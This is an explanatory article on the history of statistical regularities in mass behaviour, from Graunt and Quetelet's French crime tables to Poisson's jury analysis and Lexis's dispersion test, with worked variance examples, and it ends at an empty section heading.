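# Statistical regularities of mass human behavior, from Quetelet to online experiments

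## Why totals can be steady when individuals are unpredictable

A statistical regularity of mass behavior is a count or proportion that stays nearly the same from year to year in a large population, although nobody can predict the individual events that make it up. Deaths, births, marriages and crimes show such regularities. Scholars began to notice them in the seventeenth century, and in the 1820s the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet found them in French crime tables. Probability theory explains why they arise and why some totals are much less steady than the size of the population would suggest.

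In a 1662 book, later reprinted in *The Economic Writings of Sir William Petty*, the London merchant John Graunt used the bills of mortality, the city's published lists of burials, to study causes of death. He observed that consumption, gout, drowning and suicide accounted for a constant share of all burials, while plague, smallpox and measles could kill ten times as many people in some years or months as in others. In *An Argument for Divine Providence* (1710), the physician John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls were christened in London in each of 82 years. He calculated that if each year were a fair coin toss, the odds against such a run would be about 4.8 trillion trillion to one, and concluded that "Art, not Chance" governed births. The Prussian pastor Johann Peter Süssmilch, in *Die göttliche Ordnung in denen Veränderungen des menschlichen Geschlechts*, put the long-run ratio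 at 1,050 boys to 1,000 girls. In a passage that Esenwein-Rothe translates in *Süssmilch, Johann Peter*, he insists that such rules become visible only after one has gathered cases over many years and whole provinces. Early in the nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace heard at the post office that the number of letters set aside for defective addresses changed little from year to year. He attributed this to the ordinary effect of chance over large numbers, not to design.

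Arbuthnot had missed that possibility because, as Hacking explains in *Public amateurs, secret bureaucrats*, he took chance to mean equal chances. According to *Glimpses at the history of sex ratio studies*, Nicholas Bernoulli replied that chance could produce more boys every year. With 10,000 births a year at Graunt's London ratio of 14 boys to 13 girls, the expected surplus of boys is 370. Chance typically moves that surplus by about 100 either way, so girls would outnumber boys in roughly one year in ten thousand. A run of 82 years with more boys is therefore to be expected.

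### Independent chances

A rate is the number of events in a period divided by the number of people who could have had one. If 1,000 people in a population of a million die in a year, the death rate is 1 in 1,000. (Graunt had no census to divide by, which is why his proportions compare one cause of death with all burials.)

Independence means that once you know two people's probabilities, learning one's outcome doesn't help you predict the other's. Two people of eighty both face a high risk of dying within the year, but their deaths are independent if learning that one has died doesn't change your estimate of the other's risk. A shared infection or a house fire would make their deaths dependent. In real populations, independence is usually an approximation. If the sexes of siblings were independent, the number of girls in families of a given size would follow the same pattern as the number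 of heads in repeated tosses of one coin. According to a University of Oslo blog post, this pattern fits reasonably well, particularly in families of two to four children, but independence does not hold completely.

If each of n people has the same probability p of some event, and we score 1 for a person who has it and 0 for a person who does not, the sum of the scores averages np. The variance of a single score, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p). Squaring the total's deviation from np gives the sum of each person's squared deviation, plus products of different people's deviations. If the scores are independent, those products average zero because the positive and negative ones cancel, so the variance of the total is n·p(1 − p).

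The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far yearly totals typically fall from the average. About two-thirds of years fall within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95% within two. Since the variance grows in proportion to n, the standard deviation grows only as the square root of n, while the expected total grows in proportion to n. With four times as many people, the expected number of events is four times as large, but the standard deviation only doubles.

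The law of large numbers follows. For any margin ε, the chance that the observed rate differs from p by more than ε is at most p(1 − p)/(nε²), which shrinks toward zero as n grows. Jacob Bernoulli, Nicholas's uncle, proved the first version, which appeared in print in 1713, but the idea was older. In a manuscript of the early 1680s that Sheynin (2014) translates in *Studies in the History of Statistics and Probability*, Leibniz estimated that 322 of 10,000 men aged fifty would die in the next year, and added that the larger the number, the less noticeable the error would be. In Sheynin's judgment, Graunt believed that the ratios were stable but had no theory of why.

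If each of a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event in a given year, the expected total is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 32, or 3% of the total. Most years will have between 940 and 1,060 events, and the total should differ from 1,000 by 100 or more about once in six centuries. With only 10,000 such people, the expected total is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3.2, or 32%, so a year with 5 events or 15 would be unremarkable. Each person's risk is the same in both populations, and nobody can tell from either total who will be affected.

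Totals can be steady even when people's risks differ. Suppose that 100,000 of the million have a risk of 1 in 100 and the other 900,000 have no risk. The expected total is again 1,000, and the standard deviation is 31. An official who sees only the yearly totals could hardly distinguish this population from one in which everyone has the same risk, although a forecaster with the right data on individuals could predict individual outcomes far better in this one. In the extreme case, exactly 1,000 people are certain to have the event and nobody else can have it, so the total is always 1,000. A steady total therefore shows at most that the sum can be predicted without predicting individuals, not that individuals are unpredictable in principle.

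### Common causes

All of this assumed that p stays constant. A common cause, such as an epidemic, a law or a price, shifts many people's probabilities at once. Plague was one such cause in Graunt's burial data. The bills recorded 11 plague deaths in London in 1624, 35,417 in 1625 and 134 in 1626. Independent chance could not produce a jump that large in a city of a few hundred thousand people.

To allow for common causes, let p itself vary from year to year, and let outcomes be independent within each year once that year's p is settled. The variance of the total then has two parts:

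n·E[p(1 − p)] + n²·Var(p)

Here E means the average over years, and Var(p) is the variance of the yearly probability. The left term, as before, is the variation around each year's expected total due to individual chance. The right term comes from changes in that expected total from year to year. It has a factor of n² because a shift in p affects everyone in the same direction, so the effects don't cancel.

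Suppose p averages 1 in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 1 in 10,000. For the million people, individual luck contributes a variance of about 1,000, as before, and variation in p adds 10,000. The standard deviation of the total rises from 32 to about 105. The table gives the same calculation for a smaller and a larger population.

| People | Expected events | Spread if p is fixed | Spread if p moves by 10% |
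|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 (32%) | 3.3 (33%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 (3.2%) | 105 (10.5%) |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 316 (0.3%) | 10,005 (10.0%) |

In the small population, the effect of the common cause is practically undetectable because individual luck causes much more variation. In the largest, the common cause accounts for nearly all the variation, and adding more people would not bring the relative spread below 10%. Luck and the common cause contribute equally when the expected total is about 100 events.

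A common cause can widen the spread of a total even when its effect is very hard to detect among individuals. In the million-person example, the shared movement of p creates a correlation of about 0.00001 between any two people's outcomes. A researcher who studied pairs of neighbors would call them independent. But the population contains some 500 billion pairs, and together their correlations more than triple the spread of the total.

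Arbuthnot's christening records are an early real case of totals varying more than chance predicts. In *Arbuthnot and the Human Sex Ratio*, Campbell calculated that the yearly proportion of boys had a variance of 0.00005, twice what chance would give with 10,000 births a year. The proportion typically differed from its average by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.5 expected from chance. Variation of about half a percentage point in the underlying probability of a boy would produce this excess. Statisticians later used the comparison between observed spread and chance spread, called the dispersion ratio, to test for stability.

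The cause of the variation in the proportion is less clear. An earlier historian, Anders Hald, blamed errors in the records, with some reason. Religious disputes kept many parents from having their children baptized in the 1650s, and Graunt thought that the true number of births in 1659 was more than double the 5,670 recorded christenings. But when Campbell left out the two decades up to 1660, the variance fell only to 0.00004, still about double what chance would produce given the larger christening totals of the remaining years. Campbell suspects disease, because epidemics might affect pregnancies and adults differently. The number of births explains only about a tenth of the variation in the proportion of boys. Arbuthnot drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, that the proportion was steadier than chance would allow.

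### Three different forecasts

A forecaster of mass behavior may want to predict a total when nothing changes, how a total will respond to some change, or the outcome for one person. Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of ability at the others.

When conditions don't change, a forecaster can predict a total without knowing its causes, as long as the population is large and the probability p is steady. Last year's figure is often good enough. Süssmilch found about 125 births for every 100 deaths and, according to Esenwein-Rothe, used the ratio to predict that the population would tend to double every century, barring plagues and wars.

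To forecast how a total will respond to a change, we need to know what affects the total, and a long, steady series may contain no information about that. If a price stayed the same for thirty years, we can't tell from the sales figures for those years how a higher price would affect sales. Süssmilch tried this kind of forecast too. He argued that as the population grew, farmland would become scarce, couples would marry later and births would fall, until a shortage of labor reversed the process. Hacking reports that Prussian figures matched this forecast until 1800, leaving aside the Seven Years' War, for which there were no statistics. The match is encouraging but rather weak support, because much else changed in Prussia over those sixty years and there was no similar country without the land shortage to compare it with.

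Forecasting what will happen to one person depends on how much risks differ between people and whether anyone can measure the differences. Graunt offered to insure any man then sane, at one in a thousand, against dying a lunatic in Bedlam within seven years, because no more than about one in 1,500 people had died that way. The offer might have been sound business over many clients, but Graunt knew nothing about any particular client except the rate. High accuracy can also be misleading. In the population with a 1 in 1,000 risk, a forecaster who predicts "no event" for everybody is right 99.9% of the time but identifies none of the thousand people who have one.

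The standard way to learn how a total responds to a change is a randomized experiment, which companies call an A/B test. The experimenter randomly assigns people to a group that gets the change or a group that doesn't, then compares the groups' average outcomes. The difference estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much the change shifts the mean outcome of a population. Nobody can observe the effect on a single person, because that would require seeing the same person's outcome both with and without the change. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things no one thought to measure, so each group's average can stand in for what the other's would have been.

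Random assignment also keeps common causes from distorting a comparison. Suppose a policy cuts the 1 in 1,000 risk by a tenth, in a population of 100 million where p already moves by 10% a year. Comparing the year before with the year after would hardly reveal the effect, since the expected fall of 10,000 events is no bigger than an ordinary year's swing. If half the population is chosen at random to get the policy, both halves experience the same year's conditions. We would then expect about 50,000 events in the half without the policy and about 45,000 in the half with it, while luck alone would typically produce a gap of around 300. Experiments on rare events need to be very large, because with only a million people the same experiment would compare 500 events with 450, with a typical chance gap of 31, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

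The average effect of a treatment doesn't show how many people it helped or harmed. A treatment that prevents a net 50 events may have prevented 50 and caused none, or prevented 200 and caused 150, and the group totals would be the same. The experimenter also can't identify the people whom the treatment spared.

An aggregate lever is a change that someone makes to a whole population, or to a random part of it, without using predictions about individuals to choose who is affected. Taxes and preselected options on forms are examples. In the variance formula, an aggregate lever is a common cause that someone controls. Its effect on the total grows in proportion to n, while the scatter from individual luck grows only as the square root of n. Cutting a 1 in 1,000 annual risk by a tenth removes one event a year among 10,000 people, which no one would notice, and 10,000 events a year among 100 million.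 Whoever sets the lever doesn't need forecasts about individuals, only a decent estimate of the average treatment effect and some reason to think that an effect measured in one place and year will carry over to the next.

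## Quetelet's tables of French crime, 1826 to 1829

In 1825 the French Ministry of Justice set up the first centralized national system for reporting crime. Each department supplied quarterly records of every criminal charge, with the age, sex and occupation of the accused (Friendly, 2022, *The Life and Works of Andre-Michel Guerry, Revisited*). The first yearly volume, the *Compte général*, came out in 1827. Quetelet had learned probability theory from Laplace and others in Paris, where his government had sent him to study the observatory. His English translator suspects that he turned to studying people partly because his promised observatory in Brussels took so long to build.

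Quetelet read *Recherches sur le penchant au crime aux différens ages* to the Brussels academy on 9 July 1831, and a second edition appeared in 1833. The English translation of that edition, *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1984), gives these figures for people tried at the assize courts, where juries heard the serious cases.

| Year | Accused | Convicted | Convicted per 100 | Accused of crimes against persons | Accused of crimes against property |
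|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1826 | 6,988 | 4,348 | 62 | 1,907 | 5,081 |
| 1827 | 6,929 | 4,236 | 61 | 1,911 | 5,018 |
| 1828 | 7,396 | 4,551 | 61 | 1,844 | 5,552 |
| 1829 | 7,373 | 4,475 | 61 | 1,791 | 5,582 |

France had about 32 million inhabitants, of whom an average of one in 4,463 was accused each year. The yearly number of accused averaged about 7,170 and never differed from that average by more than 3.4%. The two categories of crime varied more than the total. Over the four years, accusations of crimes against property rose by a tenth, while accusations of crimes against persons fell by 6%.

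Manslaughter surprised Quetelet most, because about two in five cases arose from quarrels in bars and nobody plans those. He nevertheless counted 241, 234, 227 and 231 cases in the four years, and even the weapons recurred. Killers used stones in 20, 20, 21 and 21 cases. He was less struck by kicks and punches, which accounted for 28, 12, 21 and 23, although swings of that size are normal in such small counts. (The dispersion ratio, which could have tested these series against chance, came later.)

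Four similar years in France were weak evidence for a law of society, because court totals in other countries could be far less steady. In *Note sur la proportion des condamnations prononcées par les jurys*, the French mathematician Poisson divided the English figures for 1805 to 1832 into four periods of seven years. The average number of people accused each year was nearly 5,000 in the first period, then 6,000, 9,000 and 13,000.

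### From counts to a propensity for crime

Quetelet defined the propensity for crime as the probability that people in similar circumstances will commit one. He knew readers would find it absurd to put a number on a moral quality, so he began with the example of courage. He thought nobody would object to rating two men's courage at five to three if, given equal opportunities, one performed about 500 brave acts every year and the other about 300. No one can arrange such equal opportunities or count the acts, but Quetelet argued that the courts had done something close to this for theft, provided one compared large groups instead of individuals.

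France had about as many men aged 21 to 25 as men aged 35 to 40, and Quetelet assumed that both groups had the same opportunities to steal and committed similarly serious thefts. Over the four years, there were about five accusations of theft against the younger men for every three against the older men. The ratio was almost exactly five to three in two of the years, slightly higher in another and slightly lower in the fourth.

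For age groups of unequal size he divided the number of accused by the group's share of the population. The courts tried 5,277 people aged 25 to 30 and only 4,607 aged 21 to 25, but there were more people in the older group, so the younger one had the slightly higher rate. Setting the peak rate at 1, he obtained these figures for both sexes together:

| Age | Relative propensity for crime |
|---|---|
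| 16 to 21 | 0.76 |
| 21 to 25 | 1.00 |
| 25 to 30 | 0.97 |
| 35 to 40 | 0.59 |
| 50 to 55 | 0.33 |
| 65 to 70 | 0.16 |

He even fitted a curve to them:

y = (1 − sin x) / (1 + 2^(18 − x))

Here x is age, treated as an angle on a scale where 100 is a right angle. The denominator is enormous in childhood, which keeps y near zero, and close to 1 by the mid-twenties. After that, the falling numerator brings y down to zero at age 100. The fit is loose. At ages 35 to 40, the formula gives 0.71 of the peak, while the courts' figures give 0.59. Quetelet admitted that the formula suited women better than men.

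Quetelet noted two problems that matter more than the fit. Many offenders over 25 were already in prison and could not be accused of anything new, so the tables understate older people's propensity for crime by an unknown amount. The population tables were also out of date.

Even at the peak age, courts tried only about one person in 1,900 each year. Quetelet accepted that he could not measure the propensities of two particular men, since years might pass without either committing a crime. Because his rates combine everyone in a group, they also can't show whether each person ran the same small risk or a few people ran a large one. Calling the rate a propensity of people aged 21 to 25 suggests that they all ran the same risk, but the tables don't support that explanation over the other.

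### Crimes that never reached a court

To measure the propensity to commit crimes, Quetelet needed a count of crimes, but he had only a count of people on trial. The botanist Alphonse de Candolle had pointed out this problem in 1830. Quetelet wrote that unless courts judged a nearly constant share of all crimes, everything that anyone had concluded from criminal statistics would be "false and absurd".

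Let C be the true number of crimes and s the share that comes before a court, so that the recorded number is sC. If s is the same in two years, the ratio of the recorded numbers equals the ratio of the true numbers, whatever the value of s. The same holds for two age groups if the police catch both equally well. Quetelet expected s to be close to 1 for murder, because people notice when someone disappears, and very low for petty theft, which victims often overlook or decline to report. Comparisons within one type of crime are still valid as long as its share stays constant. He thought it would, if the police stayed as active, criminals hid as carefully and victims complained as readily as before.

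Quetelet assumed that a constant share of crimes reached court, but his evidence, the steadiness of the recorded numbers, supports this only weakly. The recorded number is the total number of crimes multiplied by the share that reach court, and it can stay constant while both change. If crimes rose by 10% while the share reaching court fell from 50% to 45.5%, the courts would record almost the same number as before. Such a close cancellation is unlikely in any one year and less likely over several, so the steady numbers are some evidence for his assumption. But they can't rule out slow drift in both factors, and they don't support the claim that police caught men of 22 and men of 38 at the same rate.

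### Causes and the average man

Quetelet divided causes into constant and accidental ones to explain why bar brawls could produce a steady total. Constant causes, such as age, sex and the seasons, act in the same direction on many people year after year. Accidental causes, such as a chance meeting or an insult, change individual outcomes in either direction and largely cancel out in a large population. This explanation is the law of large numbers applied to causes, and it leaves out temporary causes that affect many people at once, such as epidemics.

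Quetelet also tried to measure the constant causes in *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, published in Paris in 1835 and in English in 1842. He used conviction rates from 1825 to 1830. Juries convicted 61.4 of every 100 people accused, but only 48 of 100 accused of crimes against persons, 58 of 100 women and 40 of 100 people with a higher education. He measured a cause's influence by dividing the difference between a group's rate and the general rate by the general rate. The result is (61.4 − 40)/61.4, or 0.35, for higher education and 0.06 for being a woman.

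The score describes reasonably well how groups differed, though Quetelet warned that few of the accused had a higher education. It is a much weaker measure of causes. Educated defendants tended to be richer and could pay for a good defense, as he noted, so we can't use the score to predict how many more acquittals would follow if more people went to school.

Quetelet summed all this up in the average man, "un être fictif" (a fictional being) who is to society what the center of gravity is to a physical body. His height is the mean height of the nation, and his propensity for crime at 23 is the rate for people of about that age. This is harmless as a summary of the data, but Quetelet also called the average man the type of his nation, and by 1835 he was arguing that a person with all the average qualities of the age would represent everything great, beautiful and good. The averages don't support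 that claim. They don't even show that anyone resembles the average man, least of all in crime, where nearly everyone's yearly number of trials is zero and the average is a small fraction.

### The forecast for 1830

Quetelet wrote the memoir before seeing the French figures for 1830. He predicted that the courts would again try about one inhabitant in 4,463 and convict 61 of every 100 people tried, but he considered the forecast less probable for 1831 and still less for later years. It also depended on the causes staying the same. He expected the figures to change if France changed. If they changed when France had not visibly changed, he would conclude that some cause had changed without his noticing.

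Under that condition, hardly any result could have counted against him, because he could not measure the causes separately from the totals. He also knew that France had changed, since a revolution had overthrown Charles X in July 1830, a year before he read the memoir.

The 1830 figures he later published were close to his forecast. The courts tried 6,962 people, 3% fewer than the 7,170 or so he had predicted, and convicted 59 in 100. Repeating the 1829 total would have given a forecast 6% too high. In 1831 the number of accused rose to 7,606, 6% above the forecast, and the conviction rate dropped to about 54 in 100. The average number of accused over the two years was within 2% of his figure. The share of the accused who could neither read nor write was 61 in 100 in both 1828–1829 and 1830–1831.

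Quetelet blamed the low number for 1830 on the revolution, which had closed the courts for a time. He was probably right, and some of the extra trials in 1831 may have been cases left over from 1830. But this explanation conflicts with his assumption about hidden crime, because the closures changed the share of crimes that came to trial. No one could have distinguished that change from a fall in crime using the tables alone.

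### Guerry's parallel discovery

André-Michel Guerry was finding the same regularities. He was a young lawyer who compiled crime data at the ministry in Paris, and he became its director of criminal statistics in 1830. He divided France into five regions and calculated each region's share of the country's crimes. From 1825 to 1829, the North's share of crimes against property was 41, 42, 42, 43 and 44 percent, and the center's was 12, 12, 11, 12 and 13 percent. Guerry presented his results to the academy in Paris in July 1832 and published them in 1833. According to Friendly, his percentages were more direct evidence of constancy than Quetelet's counts.

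Guerry had sent some of these numbers to Quetelet in a letter of September 1831. Quetelet printed the letter at the end of his memoir, remarking that Guerry's work could appear only after his own, and later repeated in print that he had come first. Most historians accept that Quetelet published first. Friendly puts the gap at a year at most, and agrees with the criminologist Leon Radzinowicz that Guerry did as much as Quetelet to found the sociology of crime.

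The two men measured crime differently, and the difference soon became important. Guerry argued for counting the people accused rather than those convicted, because a jury might acquit for many reasons unrelated to whether a crime had taken place.

### The jury rule of 1831

French juries had twelve members, and until 1831 seven votes were enough to convict. That year a new law raised the requirement to eight. In *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases*, Poisson developed a mathematical theory of jury verdicts, but he estimated the new rule's effect by simple subtraction. Under the old law, juries had to report when they convicted by seven votes to five, and according to the records, 7 in every 100 people accused were convicted by that majority. Subtracting these from the 61 in 100 convicted in all leaves 54 convicted by at least eight votes. In 1831 the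 courts recorded convictions for about 54 in 100.

Poisson could estimate the law's overall effect from data that courts had gathered before it took effect, without predicting how any juror would vote or which defendants would benefit. Applying the bare-majority share to the 7,606 people tried in 1831 gives about 530 whom juries would have convicted under the old rule. He needed the breakdown of votes as well as steady yearly totals, because the breakdown showed how many convictions met the old threshold but not the new one.

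His subtraction also assumes that the mix of cases stayed the same and that jurors voted as before. But a juror who knows that seven votes no longer suffice could argue harder for conviction, or be less willing to hold out against it. The close match suggests that any such changes were small or offset each other, but it depends partly on the choice of baseline. The conviction rate had been falling since 1825, from 63.5 in 100 to 59.3 in 1830. Measured from 1830, the drop is about five percentage points instead of seven. Chance can't explain either figure, since with 7,000 trials a year it would typically move the rate by only 0.6 of a point. The revolution is harder to rule out as a cause, because Quetelet thought that people became more cautious about condemning anyone after political upheavals.

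The conviction rate changed more in Belgium over the same period. Belgium kept the French criminal code but had no juries under Dutch rule. Panels of five judges decided cases by majority and convicted about 82 in 100 defendants. Belgium restored the jury in mid-1831, and the conviction rates over the next three years were 59, 60 and 61 in 100, almost exactly the old French level. This fall also followed a revolution, but it was more than twenty points and ended at the usual rate for French juries, so it is hard to attribute to anything except the change from judges to juries.

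Some reforms changed the conviction rate much less. A French law of 1827 widened the pool of citizens from which officials drew jurors. Acquittals rose only from 38 in 100 accused in the three years before it took effect to 39 in the three years after. Sentences changed more. The heavier class of punishment fell from 41 to 35 in 100 accused, and the lighter class rose from 21 to 26.

The 1831 figures also support Guerry's choice of measure. The number of people tried rose by 9% that year while the number convicted fell slightly, so an official who judged crime by convictions would have reported a small improvement.

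Politicians wanted to use the mathematics for a harder problem, estimating how many of the people convicted by juries were innocent. When the French parliament debated the jury law again in 1835, some speakers relied on a formula of Laplace's that seemed to show many errors in verdicts of seven to five. One said that even at eight to four, one verdict in eight was wrong, so on average one of every eight people sent to the scaffold was innocent. Other members shouted him down. In 1838 the statistician Bienaymé objected in *Probabilité des jugements et des témoignages* that the formula was faulty. Its results also could not be checked, because no independent record showed who was guilty. Court records could show how often juries split seven to five, but the error rate came entirely from assumptions about how reliable jurors were.

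### Quetelet's policy conclusion

Quetelet called the yearly count of prison terms, convict labor and executions a budget that France paid more regularly than its taxes, and he wanted legislators to reduce it. In the 1831 memoir he thought people could alter the causes of crime, but only very slowly. The jury reform of that same year changed the national conviction rate within months, though changing how often people commit crimes may well take longer.

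He was much less sure which reforms would help. His maps did not support the view, held by many of his contemporaries, that schooling and prosperity would reduce crime. Creuse, one of the poorest departments in France, had the fewest convictions for crimes against persons relative to its population, one per 210,777 inhabitants compared with one per 34,168 nationally. Of the people accused there, 80 percent could neither read nor write. Quetelet suspected that sudden falls from comfort into misery drove people to crime, especially in manufacturing towns where the poor lived in sight of great wealth. This was a guess based on comparing places, and he had no example of a government that had softened such shocks and then seen crime fall.

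By 1835 Quetelet had put the general conclusion more strongly. He wrote that society "prepares the ground" for crimes and that the criminal is only the instrument, in a passage quoted in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime* (2006). He granted that this seemed discouraging at first but found it comforting on reflection, because if the same causes produced the same number of crimes every year, people could lower the number by changing their institutions, habits and education.

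## London suicides, horse kicks and Lexis's test of stability

Quetelet hoped that governments would lower the yearly number of crimes by changing society. The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle used the same kind of figures to argue that individuals have almost no influence on such totals. In *History of Civilization in England* (1857), he wanted to make history a science with laws as firm as those of physics, and he considered official statistics the best proof that such laws exist.

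Buckle's main example was suicide, because no other offence seemed to depend so completely on one person's will. London recorded 266 suicides in 1846, 256 in 1847, 247 in 1848, 213 in 1849 and 229 in 1850. Buckle blamed a railway panic for the high figure in 1846, but he was struck that the total stayed near 240 while politics, trade and food prices kept changing. He concluded that as long as social conditions stay the same, "a certain number of persons must put an end to their own life". In his view, individual circumstances determined who they would be, but society made the deaths necessary, and neither love of life nor fear of another world could prevent them. Five years of data was little support for so broad a claim, though nobody had published a longer complete series for London.

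Buckle also cited the post offices of London and Paris, which found that nearly the same proportion of letter writers forgot to address their letters every year. Laplace had already attributed this regularity to chance. Buckle's other example was that the number of people accused of crimes in France from 1826 to 1844 was about equal to the number of male deaths in Paris, and fluctuated less. The comparison is fair in one respect, because chance alone would make two totals of similar size vary by similar amounts. But Paris had a cholera epidemic in 1832, which made its death totals a weak standard of steadiness.

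The number of marriages did not stay constant. According to Buckle, it followed the price of corn and average earnings, and had no connection with personal feelings. The link to prices and earnings is a good example of a common cause, since expensive bread affects many couples at once. But it doesn't follow that feelings play no part. A high price may lead couples to put off a wedding, but whether they want to marry, and whom, still depends on their feelings.

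### The dispute over free will

Buckle's opponents held that people have free will and know it from their own experience. Buckle cited Samuel Johnson's remark that "we know our will is free, and there's an end on't". He answered that people are also sometimes conscious of seeing ghosts, so consciousness is unreliable evidence. He defined free will as a power to act independently of motives, and rejected both it and predestination. He thought every action follows from motives and every motive from earlier causes, so anyone who knew all the causes could predict the action with certainty.

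He also assumed that if each person acted on some capricious principle of their own, the totals would be irregular. The totals were regular, so he concluded that people did not act that way.

The assumption is false. If two million Londoners acted on pure caprice, and each had a 1 in 8,300 chance of suicide in any year, the expected total would be about 242, with a standard deviation of 16, and most years would fall between 211 and 273. All five of Buckle's figures are inside that range, so his series is compatible with both completely capricious and completely determined choices, and can't be used to decide between them.

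Robert Campbell, a Cambridge fellow, argued in *On a Test for Ascertaining whether an Observed Degree of Uniformity* (1859) that before drawing moral conclusions from uniform figures, one should ask whether they are more uniform than chance would make them. If they are not, he wrote, the argument becomes "a pure metaphysical question" with no practical result.

A steady suicide rate also doesn't compel anyone to die. If one person who would have died decides to live, the total falls by one, because under the theory of independent chances that decision doesn't make anyone else more likely to die. Buckle's word "must" would be literally true only if someone else had to take that person's place. He also thought lawgivers were foolish to try to reduce suicide, but a later change in Britain's household gas lowered the national rate.

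### Lexis's dispersion ratio

The German economist Wilhelm Lexis turned Campbell's question into a standard test. He set it out most fully in an 1879 paper, reprinted in *Abhandlungen zur Theorie der Bevölkerungs- und Moralstatistik* (1903). Heiss's *Lexis, Wilhelm* (1968) lists Campbell among Lexis's possible forerunners. The French actuary Émile Dormoy had also developed similar ideas in 1874.

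The test starts from a series of yearly proportions, such as the share of births that are boys. Over n years, their observed spread is

R = √[ sum of (each year's proportion − average)² / (n − 1) ]

Now suppose that every case in every year is an independent draw with the same probability v. With g cases a year, chance alone would give the proportions a spread of

r = √[ v(1 − v) / g ]

The dispersion ratio is Q = R/r. Lexis multiplied both spreads by about 0.67 to get the deviation that half the years exceed, but this factor cancels in the ratio. For counts of rare events, the chance spread is almost exactly the square root of the expected count. Some later works, including Hertz's *Lexis, Wilhelm*, define Q as a ratio of variances, which is the square of the ratio used here.

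If Q is close to 1, the series varies about as much as draws from an urn with a constant mixture of balls. If Q is clearly above 1, something besides chance adds to the variation, and the simplest explanation is a change in the underlying probability. Lexis called this effect of common causes the physical component. He calculated it by subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance and taking the square root.

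A value truly below 1 would mean that the cases are not independent. Lexis gave the example of a law that sets the army at 2% of the male population. Officials enforcing it would make up any shortage, so the proportion would vary much less than in an army of volunteers. A society that fixed its number of suicides would produce the same pattern. Lexis wrote that in ordinary social data, the laws of probability only reflect the general conditions under which each event can occur, and do not compel the results.

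Figures that are too steady can also be a sign of bad data. An official table of French stillbirths, in a collection that Quetelet had co-edited, gave a ratio of boys to girls that stayed between 1.4480 and 1.4481 throughout the 1830s. One doctoral student took this for an extraordinary coincidence. Lexis calculated the ratio back to the start of the century and kept getting 1.448. Stillbirths were also exactly 3.276% of all births in every year before 1841, and both numbers matched the averages for 1841 to 1845, the first five years in which France collected the data regularly. He concluded that somebody had calculated the earlier figures from the later averages.

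### Buckle's and Quetelet's figures under the test

The table applies the ratio to Buckle's suicide counts and Quetelet's French court figures. The calculations are original to this report, and "spread" means standard deviation.

| Series | Yearly average | Observed spread | Spread from chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London suicides, 1846–1850 | 242 | 21 | 16 | 1.4 |
| All accused in France, 1826–1829 | 7,171 | 247 | 85 | 2.9 |
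| Accused of crimes against persons | 1,863 | 57 | 43 | 1.3 |
| Accused of crimes against property | 5,308 | 300 | 73 | 4.1 |
| French manslaughter cases | 233 | 6 | 15 | 0.4 |

London's suicides varied somewhat more than chance predicts, but five years are too few to rule out chance. Heiss reports a result by the Russian statistician Alexander Chuprov that when only chance is at work, Q² averages 1 and has a variance of about 2/(n − 1), where n is the number of years. For five years, that gives a standard deviation of 0.7. London's Q² is 1.9, little more than one standard deviation above 1, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high in about one five-year run out of nine. Buckle's figures therefore show no sign of a quota, which would have pushed Q below 1, and no clear sign of a changing rate.

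The French total, by contrast, has a Q² of 8.5. If the cases were independent, chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 85,000 four-year runs. Accomplices could explain part of the excess, because people accused together are not independent cases, but to explain all of it, the accused would have to have come in groups of eight or nine. A change in the underlying rate is much more likely, mainly for crimes against property, whose total jumped between 1827 and 1828.

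The yearly totals behind Quetelet's famous regularity thus varied more than chance alone would predict. They looked steady because the counts were large. If the events had been independent, a yearly total averaging 7,171 would have stayed within about 1.2% of that average in two years out of three, but the actual spread was 3.4%. London's suicides looked less regular, with a spread of 8.8%, yet chance alone can account for that variation.

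Q grows with the number of cases, so the higher Q for French crime doesn't make it more changeable than London suicide. Lexis therefore preferred to compare series by the physical component, which is about 3% of the average for the French accused and 6% for London suicides. The London series is so short, though, that the true figure could well be zero.

The manslaughter cases, which had surprised Quetelet most, are the only series here with a ratio well below 1. Four counts of independent events would be at least this even about once in 14 tries. Quetelet picked these counts out of a large set of tables because they were so even, and any large enough set will contain a few like them. They are therefore weak evidence that something held the number of killings fixed.

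### What Lexis found

The best example of a series governed by chance was the sex ratio at birth. Lexis examined 34 series of 24 values each, and Q was mostly near 1, with extremes of 0.72 and 1.32. He thought the true value of Q could not be below 1 for births, since nobody can imagine how a son in one family would cause a daughter in another. The 0.72 therefore showed how far chance could move Q, and he was willing to attribute most of the excess over 1 in the highest result to chance too.

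Figures for small populations could vary widely and still pass Lexis's test. In the Prussian district of Stralsund, with about 630 births a month, the number of boys born per 1,000 girls ranged from 930 to 1,292 between 1870 and 1872, and girls outnumbered boys in seven of the 36 months. The spread was almost exactly what would be expected from chance, so looking for a special cause of the most extreme months would have been wasted effort.

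In each of England's 45 registration counties, the sex ratio at birth from 1859 to 1871 varied about as much as chance alone would produce. The national ratio varied much less, staying between 1,035 and 1,047 boys per 1,000 girls, but its Q was 1.6, which means it still varied more than chance would explain. With more than 730,000 births a year, chance variation was small enough for a slight movement in the underlying probability to be detectable. Lexis estimated this movement at about two boys per 1,000 girls, far too little to notice in any one county.

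He also studied how many males died for every 1,000 females who died at the same age in Belgium from 1841 to 1860. In the first months of life the ratio fluctuated irregularly, and he judged that it varied no more than chance would produce. Among people aged 45 to 50 it rose from 853 in 1841 to 1,468 in 1847, after a year of severe hardship. Hunger, work and disease can evidently change the sex ratio of deaths among adults in a way that they do not among infants.

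The figures for Belgian adults were more typical of social data than the figures for births. Hertz states that Lexis found ratios above 1 in most social series, and Heiss states that the conditions for pure chance variation were rarely if ever met. Quetelet and his followers had usually assumed stability without checking.

### Deaths from horse kicks

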